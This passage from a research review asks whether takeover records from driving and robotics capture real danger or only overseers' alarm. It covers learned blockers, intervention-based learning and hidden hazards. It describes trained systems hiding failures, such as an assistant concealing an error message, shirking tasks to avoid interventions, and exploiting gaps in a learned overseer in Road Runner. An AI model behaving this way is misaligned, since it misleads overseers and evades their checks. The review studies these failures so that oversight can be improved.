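and the underestimation error is the same with the two terms exchanged. Using the ice has a large overestimation error, and passing the cones has a large underestimation error. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system trained this way either does the best thing anyway or goes wrong in at least one of two ways. It may make its results look better than they are, as when a software assistant hides the error message from a failed installation. Or it may pay a real cost to make a good impression, like a car that takes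 a long detour to avoid some harmless cones.

However, avoiding alarm often makes a planner much safer. In the log of 10,000 moments, 0.25% are dangerous, but only 0.05% of the 9,780 that look calm are. A planner that chose at random among calm-looking options would therefore choose a dangerous one about a fifth as often as a planner that chose at random among all options. Avoiding alarm protects less when something else in the planner's goal favours the hidden hazards. If the icy lane is also the fastest, a planner whose goal includes speed will choose it every time.

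A system can avoid takeovers by not doing its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lander with an overseer that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. When trained with RLIF, a method that penalises the step before a takeover, the lander learned to stay away from the ground. The severity of this problem depends on how much information the interventions give. Only the best policy avoids all interventions if the overseer steps in at every departure from the best action, but a great many policies, including useless ones, avoid them if it steps in at just one bad action.

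Their remedy adds a penalty for departing from an initial policy that already has some skill, so a lander that at first headed for a landing continues to do so. The penalty improved results most where interventions were rare or gave little information. It would help with black ice only if the initial policy already tended to avoid ice.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a planner that works much like the one in the example. Several networks learn to imitate a human's decisions to block an action. Before each move, the system simulates a few steps ahead and takes the highest predicted probability of a catastrophe across those steps. If that exceeds a threshold, a second controller searches for a safer action. On five simulated tasks, such as reaching a target without touching a barrier, the method compared well with its rivals in the number of catastrophes and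 the amount of experience it needed. However, a barrier is a danger that a human overseer can easily see. Xu and colleagues note that an overseer in a car brakes on subjective feeling rather than a model of the vehicle's dynamics. Looking further ahead does not help if the networks rate every simulated step on the ice as safe.

Avoiding alarm can also be a reasonable goal in itself. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) uses interventions to estimate which situations a supervisor considers safe, so that robots can stay within them and distract the supervisor less. This approach makes sense if something else already keeps the robots from doing harm.

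### A learned blocker in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on replacing a human overseer with a model trained to imitate that person. They wanted a system to learn by trial and error without a single catastrophe. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot do this because it has to make a mistake before learning to avoid it.

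In their method, a human watches the game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the human substitutes a safe one and the learning system receives a penalty. A dataset records each situation and proposed action, with a label for whether the human blocked it. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on these labels, the Blocker, permanently replaces the human. They set its threshold low enough that it should miss almost no catastrophes, though it will block some safe actions as a result.

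Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as one. Each of these events could be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | None |
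| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the systems caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker for Pong also worked on systems it had not been trained with, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

A comparison system received large penalties for catastrophes, with no blocking, and never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once a system had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it stopped receiving penalties, and its probability of trying the forbidden move later rose at times to as high as 0.3. A learned blocker that stays in place does not depend on the system remembering what to avoid.

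Moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen does no harm in Pong, but the Blocker learned to prevent it because the human overseers did. It learned the rule they applied, whatever their reason for it, and would presumably have learned a rule against real harm just as readily.

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote, and dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level and collect more points. Learning systems often learn to do this. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this strategy, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The system had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The researchers think the Blocker failed to prevent this because the position looks so different from others.

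They then checked the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

In this failure, the Blocker matched neither danger nor alarm. The coyote is in plain view in the corner, so a human who was watching would have blocked the move, and a Blocker that imitated the human well would have done the same. One would expect this failure when the Blocker has too little data about an unusual part of the screen and the learning system gains points by finding moves the Blocker misses.

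The wrong labels complicate this a little. Correcting the overseers' errors helped a lot, so the first Blocker had probably learned some of them. But these were slips that the same people could correct when they looked at the same frames again, whereas a driver who cannot see black ice would still miss it on a second viewing. The paper also does not say whether the errors concerned the top of the screen, so it's hard to tell how much they contributed to this failure.

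Lack of data nearly caused a failure in Space Invaders as well. After the human blocked the player from shooting the left barrier, the system learned to stay to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours. They solved this by starting some games in the middle or on the right. Overseers of cars may have a similar problem, since a car that avoids a junction after a few takeovers produces no more labels there.

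Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, collecting 120 examples took about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. Once the system had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it tried to go there only about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that system would have taken 110 days. Better systems take longer to collect examples from because they give the overseer fewer occasions to intervene. The researchers concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

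The games had no hidden dangers, so they cannot show whether a learned overseer would miss one. The Blocker saw the same screen as the humans, who decided what counted as a catastrophe.

### A test that would separate the two predictors

A better test would use scenes in which danger and alarm clearly differ, which a driving simulator could present without risk to anyone. The predictor would train on takeovers by ordinary overseers, then score two kinds of scene it had not seen before.

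In one kind of case, the predictor's inputs include a hazard that the overseer can't see. For example, lidar might detect a pedestrian in dark clothes who is about to step into the road at night but is invisible through the windscreen. In the other kind, a harmless scene frightens people. A large cardboard box might blow across the road, or a lorry might drift towards the car only as far as the lane marking, and replays show that the software avoids any contact.

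| Predictor | Score for hidden hazards | Score for frightening but harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned danger | high | low |
| Learned alarm | low | high |
| Learned neither | no clear pattern | no clear pattern |

One could summarise the result as the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen hidden hazard higher than a randomly chosen frightening scene. This probability would be 1 for a perfect danger predictor, 0 for a perfect alarm predictor, and 0.5 for a predictor that scored both kinds of scene at random.

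The test needs several checks to be fair. Other overseers should drive through the same scenes, to confirm that they take over at the cardboard box and not at the hidden pedestrian. The researchers should also replay the scenes without a takeover to confirm which ones end in harm. The training data should include pedestrians whom both the lidar and the overseer could detect. Otherwise, a low score for the hidden pedestrian might mean only that the predictor had never learned what a pedestrian looks like in lidar. A similar gap in learning caused the Blocker to fail in Road Runner. Finally, the researchers should train an identical network on the true outcomes. If that network cannot detect the hidden hazards either, the problem is in the inputs or the model rather than the takeover labels.

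Varying the training data would also be worthwhile. One version could contain only scenes in which danger and alarm agree, to test which rule the model learns when both fit. Others could include increasing numbers of scenes in which they differ, to test how many it takes before the model learns to predict alarm instead of danger.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for a model trained on takeovers. The closest design uses text. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) provided some training examples whose measurements are known to match the truth and others whose measurements may not. They found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of their datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

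One experiment on takeovers covers part of the test. *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025) used a learned model to predict what a simulated car would have done without the human's intervention. Where the human's action led to a higher total reward, the prediction supported the intervention in 94.2% of cases. But the comparison measured reward rather than harm, relied on a predicted outcome, and did not deliberately include hazards the human could not see.

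## Whether danger can be recovered from takeover records

Developers may have years of takeover records but no way to repeat the drives. Several groups have tried to improve such records afterwards by sorting takeovers by cause, modelling the overseer, or working out what the car should have done instead. Most want to improve a driving policy rather than predict harm, but their methods could do either. To recover danger from the records, a method would have to identify both the harmless scenes in which somebody took over and the dangerous ones in which nobody did.

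### Sorting takeovers by cause

*DRARL*, short for disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning, drops takeovers that the driving policy did not cause. It starts from 2,843 disengagements on public roads in Beijing and Guangzhou. It defines a reason narrowly, as another road user moving in a way that the policy has rarely met. A cyclist suddenly speeding up into a junction may count as a reason. If everyone near the car moved as the policy's past experience would suggest, the method treats the takeover as casual and discards it.

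To decide what counts as unfamiliar, a model trained on the policy's own driving history predicts where each road user could be one second later. It draws 1,000 possible positions, and the method fits a probability distribution to them. A movement is unfamiliar if

P(actual position | driving history) < 0.01%

The first unfamiliar movement before the takeover marks the start of the reason, and the takeover marks its end.

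One takeover is too little data to train on, so the method builds variations of it in a simulator. In some training runs, the cyclist repeats the recorded dash and then reacts to the car. In others, the cyclist follows the recording until just before the dash, then behaves like an ordinary simulated road user. Training therefore includes the dash without teaching the policy to expect one from every cyclist at that junction.

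The researchers reconstructed 100 cases of someone rushing across the road and 100 of an overtaking car cutting in. They trained on fewer than 5% of each kind and tested on all of them.

| Training method | Crossing: collided | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replays of the recordings | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Variations with a randomly chosen start | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
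| *DRARL* | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

In the remaining cases the car got stuck, which happened to the *DRARL* policy in 18% of the crossings and 13% of the cut-ins. The policy hardly improved when the researchers started the variations at the takeover itself, because its mistake had come earlier.

The policy did well, and collisions are an independent measure of that. But the researchers chose two kinds of plainly dangerous scene, so the results do not show how well the method separates dangerous takeovers from needless ones. To test that, they ran the method on 2,400 frames of normal driving, which they assumed to be casual takeovers. It found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of the frames, or in 99.7% when only road users within 20 metres could count as a reason.

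Nobody had taken over in those frames, so they were probably easier than real casual takeovers, in which something may have looked odd to the driver. The rates are also per frame, while the method discards a takeover only if every frame before it looks familiar. A ten-second recording at two frames per second has 20 frames. If errors were independent between frames, a 7.5% error rate would lead the method to keep 79% of casual takeovers (1 − 0.925²⁰). With the 20-metre limit, it would keep about 6%.

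A further test shows more clearly that the method does not sort by danger. The researchers put rubbish on the road that the car's perception system missed, and had a simulated driver stop for it. The method found no reason in 94.7% of 600 such frames. This is the right answer for someone improving the policy, because the policy cannot avoid an object it receives no information about. But the car was about to hit something, and a developer who used this sorting to make danger labels would delete the case. The developer would also lose cases where a policy routinely passes parked cars too closely, since parked cars are familiar. Conversely, a pedestrian who starts dancing on the pavement may be very unfamiliar without any danger.

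Like the classifiers that separate mandatory from voluntary takeovers, this method starts from the takeovers and can only remove some of them. A developer could run the same detector over the whole log and might find strange behaviour that no overseer reacted to, but somebody would still have to judge whether each case was dangerous.

### Modelling what the overseer expects

An overseer usually has to act before seeing what the robot will do, so a takeover depends on a prediction. Korkmaz and Bıyık add this prediction to the basic choice model in MILE, which stands for model-based intervention learning. If *a* is the action the person would take, then

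P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q(s, a′) − c)

Here Q is the value of an action in situation *s*, and the expectation is over the actions *a′* that the person thinks the robot might take. The constant *c* is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. The person's own action is worth 0, breaking the jar is worth −4, and *c* is 1.

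| What the person expects | What the robot would do | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks the jar | Break the jar | 99.9% |
| It breaks the jar | Stop in time | 99.9% |
| It stops in time | Break the jar | 16% |
| It stops in time | Stop in time | 16% |

The probability depends only on the first column, while the danger depends on the second. If the jar were plastic and breaking it had a value of only −1, a person who expected the arm to break it would take over in half of cases.

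MILE does not need to know the values. It assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often, in which case a difference in value equals a difference in log probability:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s)

where π is the person's own policy. The whole model then depends on that policy and the person's expectations, and MILE trains a neural network for each. Training minimises

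loss = ½ × error in predicting whether the person takes over + ½ × error in predicting what they do

The first error updates both networks and the second updates only the policy. The trained policy then runs on the robot while people supervise it again, and their new records are added to the old ones. The final deployed robot runs the policy without the model of the person's expectations.

In simulation, MILE learned from as few as 15 supervised runs and did at least as well as the five methods Korkmaz and Bıyık compared it with. However, the simulated overseers used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which must have helped. A real robot arm learned to put an octagonal block through a matching hole in 80% of attempts after four rounds of three runs each.

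Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the arm. MILE predicted their takeovers better than either an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds or always guessing that nobody would step in. This supports the formula as a description of how people decide, but it only tests how well MILE predicts alarm. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's expectations of the robot are accurate, and leave the effect of inaccurate expectations to future work. The participants had watched three runs of the robot beforehand, so their expectations were probably reasonable.

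Drivers' wrong expectations could mislead the training in either direction. If drivers take over because they wrongly expect the car to hit some cones, the training treats the takeovers as evidence against the car's plan, and the new policy may become too timid. If drivers trust the car too much, the training treats their failure to act as approval. The expectation network could in principle learn that a driver's expectations are wrong, because both it and the policy are trained on takeovers. But a takeover is equally consistent with a mistaken fear of the cones and a strong preference for another lane, and the log alone isn't enough to tell them apart. It might help to ask drivers after some takeovers what they had thought the car would do.

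Suppose, though, that a developer knew exactly what the overseer believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out what feedback would then reveal. They describe a run by its features, such as a near miss or a patch of ice, and assume that the person gives each feature a fixed value:

feedback = Σ (amount of the feature the person believes is present) × (value of the feature)

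true value = Σ (amount of the feature actually present) × (value of the feature)

For example, an overseer rates a near miss at −10 and a drive over ice she cannot see at 0. These ratings are compatible with any penalty for ice, however small or large. In a later scene, she sees ice, with nothing else wrong, and rates the scene at −50. The developer now knows how bad she considers ice and can correct the earlier 0 to −50. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs, taken over everything she observes, cover the combinations of features that can occur.

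The correction works only if the developer already knows there was ice in the earlier scene, which the theory assumes. Modelling an overseer's beliefs can therefore recover how bad she would have thought the ice was, but the developer needs another source to know it was there. The theory also assumes numerical ratings, while a takeover is only a yes or no. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

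A cruder use of the same idea seems more practical: leaving out scenes that the overseer could hardly see. Suppose overseers take over for 95 of 100 pedestrians in the road by day, but for only 10 of 100 on unlit roads at night. A model trained on all of these scenes will learn that pedestrians at night rarely lead to a takeover. If the developer leaves out the unlit scenes, a model with lidar may apply what it learned from the daytime scenes to pedestrians at night. It may also fail to, but it will no longer be trained on labels that mark the night scenes as safe.

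### Working out what the car should have done

A takeover is evidence that something was wrong with the car's plan but doesn't show what a better plan would have been. The driver's correction could serve as that plan, but it may come late or be unnecessary. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), from Nanyang Technological University and the carmaker Changan, address both problems in *Improving While Deployed*. Their records from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai included 11,162 usable takeover segments.

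In the raw logs, 35.8% of the takeovers involved navigation, such as a car failing to follow its route into a right turn. Lane changes made up 33.5% and obstacle avoidance 22.3%, and the rest involved braking, traffic signals and other issues. The navigation takeovers, the largest group, have little to do with danger, though some of the lane changes may have been very dangerous.

For each moment, the method assembles 134 possible paths for the next six seconds. They consist of 32 paths proposed by the deployed model, three randomly altered versions of each, the recorded path, and five copies of the recorded path with the driver's correction moved earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. A copy moved earlier by Δ seconds is

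new position at time t = recorded position at t + Δ − recorded position at Δ

If the driver swerved three seconds after a given moment, a copy with Δ = 2 swerves after one second. The road may not have room for the earlier swerve, and some copies left the drivable area in two of the paper's four illustrated cases. The method rejects copies whose initial speed or direction differs too much from the car's, and relies on a scoring network to evaluate the rest.

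The scoring network learns mainly from two rules. In normal driving and after a takeover, the path closest to the recorded one should score highest. In the six seconds before a takeover, the recorded path should score lower than the alternatives, with the penalty

log(1 + exp(score of the recorded path − average score of the others))

where the average is one that gives extra weight to high scores. If the recorded path scores one point above the average, the penalty is 1.31, and if it scores one point below, 0.31. When the best alternative before a takeover beats the recorded path by more than 0.1, it becomes the new training target. This happened at 34% of the moments checked. The researchers then retrained the part of the driving model that plans its path.

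They tested the result in a simulator that rebuilds real scenes from held-out takeover logs, with 587 valid cases. The figures are success rates.

| Scene | Deployed model | Trained to copy the records | Trained on rescored paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
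| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Failures fell from 171 to 108, whereas copying the records reduced them only to 145. Copying also made the car slightly worse at handling cut-ins and passing obstacles, perhaps because late reactions do the most harm there. Success was 75.93% with corrections moved by at most 1.5 seconds, and it rose to 81.48% when the researchers added copies moved by 2 and 2.5 seconds. Many of the drivers may therefore have reacted at least two seconds late, although the gain may also have come from giving the scoring network more paths to choose from.

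This is some of the best evidence that takeover records contain information about harm. The researchers measured the new model's success with automated checks, including checks for collisions with road users, objects and kerbs, rather than by further takeovers. When they trained the scoring network without the rule about the six seconds before a takeover, success fell from 81.39% to 77.16% on a slightly different set of cases, so the takeover labels themselves added about four percentage points.

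The score still doesn't measure danger, because missing a right turn lowers the score of the recorded path just as nearly hitting a street sweeper does. When Ren and colleagues tested the scoring network on its own, they measured how closely its choices matched the paths of expert drivers, which is a reasonable test of imitation but not of danger. The method also corrects targets only before takeovers, so if a driver doesn't react to a close pass, the car learns to repeat it.

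*Learning from Mistakes*, from March 2026, labels the moments before a takeover with a warning instead of a manoeuvre. It trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and written instructions and outputs a path and a short sentence about what to do. The expert driving program described earlier oversees the model and takes over if the car would hit something within one second at its present speed, fails to slow down when the expert would, or is stuck in traffic. For the second before each takeover, the researchers have no expert driving to copy, so they train the model only on a sentence such as "Stop now to avoid a collision".

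In the first round of training, these sentences raised the average time to collision (the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed) from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, but the share of routes completed successfully hardly changed. That share rose from 64.84% to 73.73% after three rounds of the full method.

The sentences can be accurate because the program has a written condition for every takeover and exact data on the simulated traffic. Ren and colleagues' drivers had neither. Adding collision warnings to their logs without first sorting the takeovers by cause would teach a car to predict a collision whenever it was about to miss a turning. The expert program's collision takeovers are already close to danger labels, so the study provides little evidence about whether danger can be recovered from human takeovers.

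It does offer some evidence for adding outcomes. A later stage trains the model in reconstructed scenes, with one penalty for departing from the expert's path and another for colliding. Without the collision penalty, the average time to collision fell from 8.16 to 7.54 seconds. This suggests that a direct record of collisions supplied something the model did not get from imitating even a very well-informed expert.

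### Adding replays, second opinions and slower reviews

A developer can combine replays with ordinary driving records to label both sides of the log:

- where the overseer took over, use the outcome of a counterfactual replay
- where nobody took over, use what happened on the road

The second group needs no replay because the system kept control. The label is now positive when the car clipped a cyclist while the driver was checking a mirror, and negative when the software would have handled a merging car. These labels reflect danger to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

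Harm is rare, with only 46 real and simulated contacts in Waymo's 6.1 million miles near Phoenix, so a developer would need to add near misses with a fixed definition, such as a time to collision below one second. A single outcome can also be misleading. If a patch of ice causes harm on 5% of passes, 19 passes out of 20 will look safe, but over many passes the share that end in harm approaches 5%.

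Ren and colleagues' test scenes give some idea of what such labels would look like. The scenes all came from takeover logs, and the deployed model passed 70.87% of them. If it was the same version that the drivers had been supervising, the 29% it failed are candidates for positive labels and the rest for negative ones. I would not treat 29% as the precision of these takeovers, because the researchers selected challenging scenes and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

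Takeovers would still be useful alongside replays because there are far more of them. A model could train on all the takeovers first and then on the replays. A simpler approach is to adjust the finished model's scores. If 2% of replayed scenes with a score of 0.5 end in contact, the developer can report 2% instead of 50%. This makes the scores more realistic but doesn't change their order, so an icy lane that scored below a row of plastic cones will stay below it.

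Several overseers could watch the same drive, with one able to take over and the others pressing a button when they would have done so. If each of three people independently misses a visible cyclist 30% of the time, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. But voting can make a shared error more common. If 80% of drivers would brake for a plastic bag, a majority of three would brake for it 90% of the time. Overseers with different information, such as one watching a display of the lidar data, would probably add more than extra people looking through the same windscreen.

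Reviewers with more time can judge danger better than any driver. They can slow the video down, consult every sensor and mark when the trouble began. They can also find a hazard that the driver missed, provided they look at the right part of the drive. A developer should hide from them whether the driver took over, since knowing about a takeover would make the scene look more dangerous. Their judgement is still alarm in the sense used here, but it is better informed than the driver's.

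Reviewing all the driving would take too long. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 6.1 million miles amount to 244,000 hours, or more than 120 years of full-time work for one person watching at normal speed. A sensible compromise is to review near misses, unfamiliar behaviour of the kind *DRARL* detects, and a random sample of the rest.

The additional labels cover different cases:

| Scene | Several drivers | Reviewer with all sensor data | Replay or outcome on the road |
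|---|---|---|---|
| A visible cyclist whom one driver missed | Usually marked | Marked | Marked if the car hits the cyclist or passes too closely |
| A plastic bag that most people brake for | Wrongly marked | Probably cleared | Cleared |
| Ice that sensors detect but people cannot see | Missed | Marked if the reviewer checks the right sensor | Marked if the car slides |
| Ice that no sensor detects | Missed | Missed | Marked if the car slides |

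I know of no study that trains a predictor on takeovers, adds each kind of label in turn and measures which one brings the predictions closest to actual danger. A company that already had the recordings and a simulator could run such a study without any new driving.

### Hazards that no overseer perceives

Suppose that drivers never notice black ice, so that

P(takeover | scene with ice) = P(takeover | same scene without ice)

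The takeovers then look the same whether the ice causes harm on 5% of passes or on 50%. A method that uses only the takeovers will therefore give the same answer in both cases, however it sorts, models or rescores them.

If overseers miss a hazard only now and then, the signal is weaker but still present in other examples. In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, their method of learning from interventions kept working when they added many false interventions and removed many real ones at random. That result doesn't cover hazards that people miss every time, which produce no signal.

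Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a set of interventions is by the largest difference in true value between any two policies that avoid interventions as far as possible:

max (value of policy 1 − value of policy 2)

This difference may be very large with black ice, because a car that always takes the icy lane can have as few takeovers as one that never does.

They tested how much their method depends on the skill of its initial policy by starting with a policy trained only on the interventions. That policy succeeded almost half the time, and further training with their method hardly changed its success rate, because the policy contained no information that the interventions lacked.

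For the ice, the missing information could come from a wheel-slip sensor, a forecast of road temperature, or the record of a car that slid.
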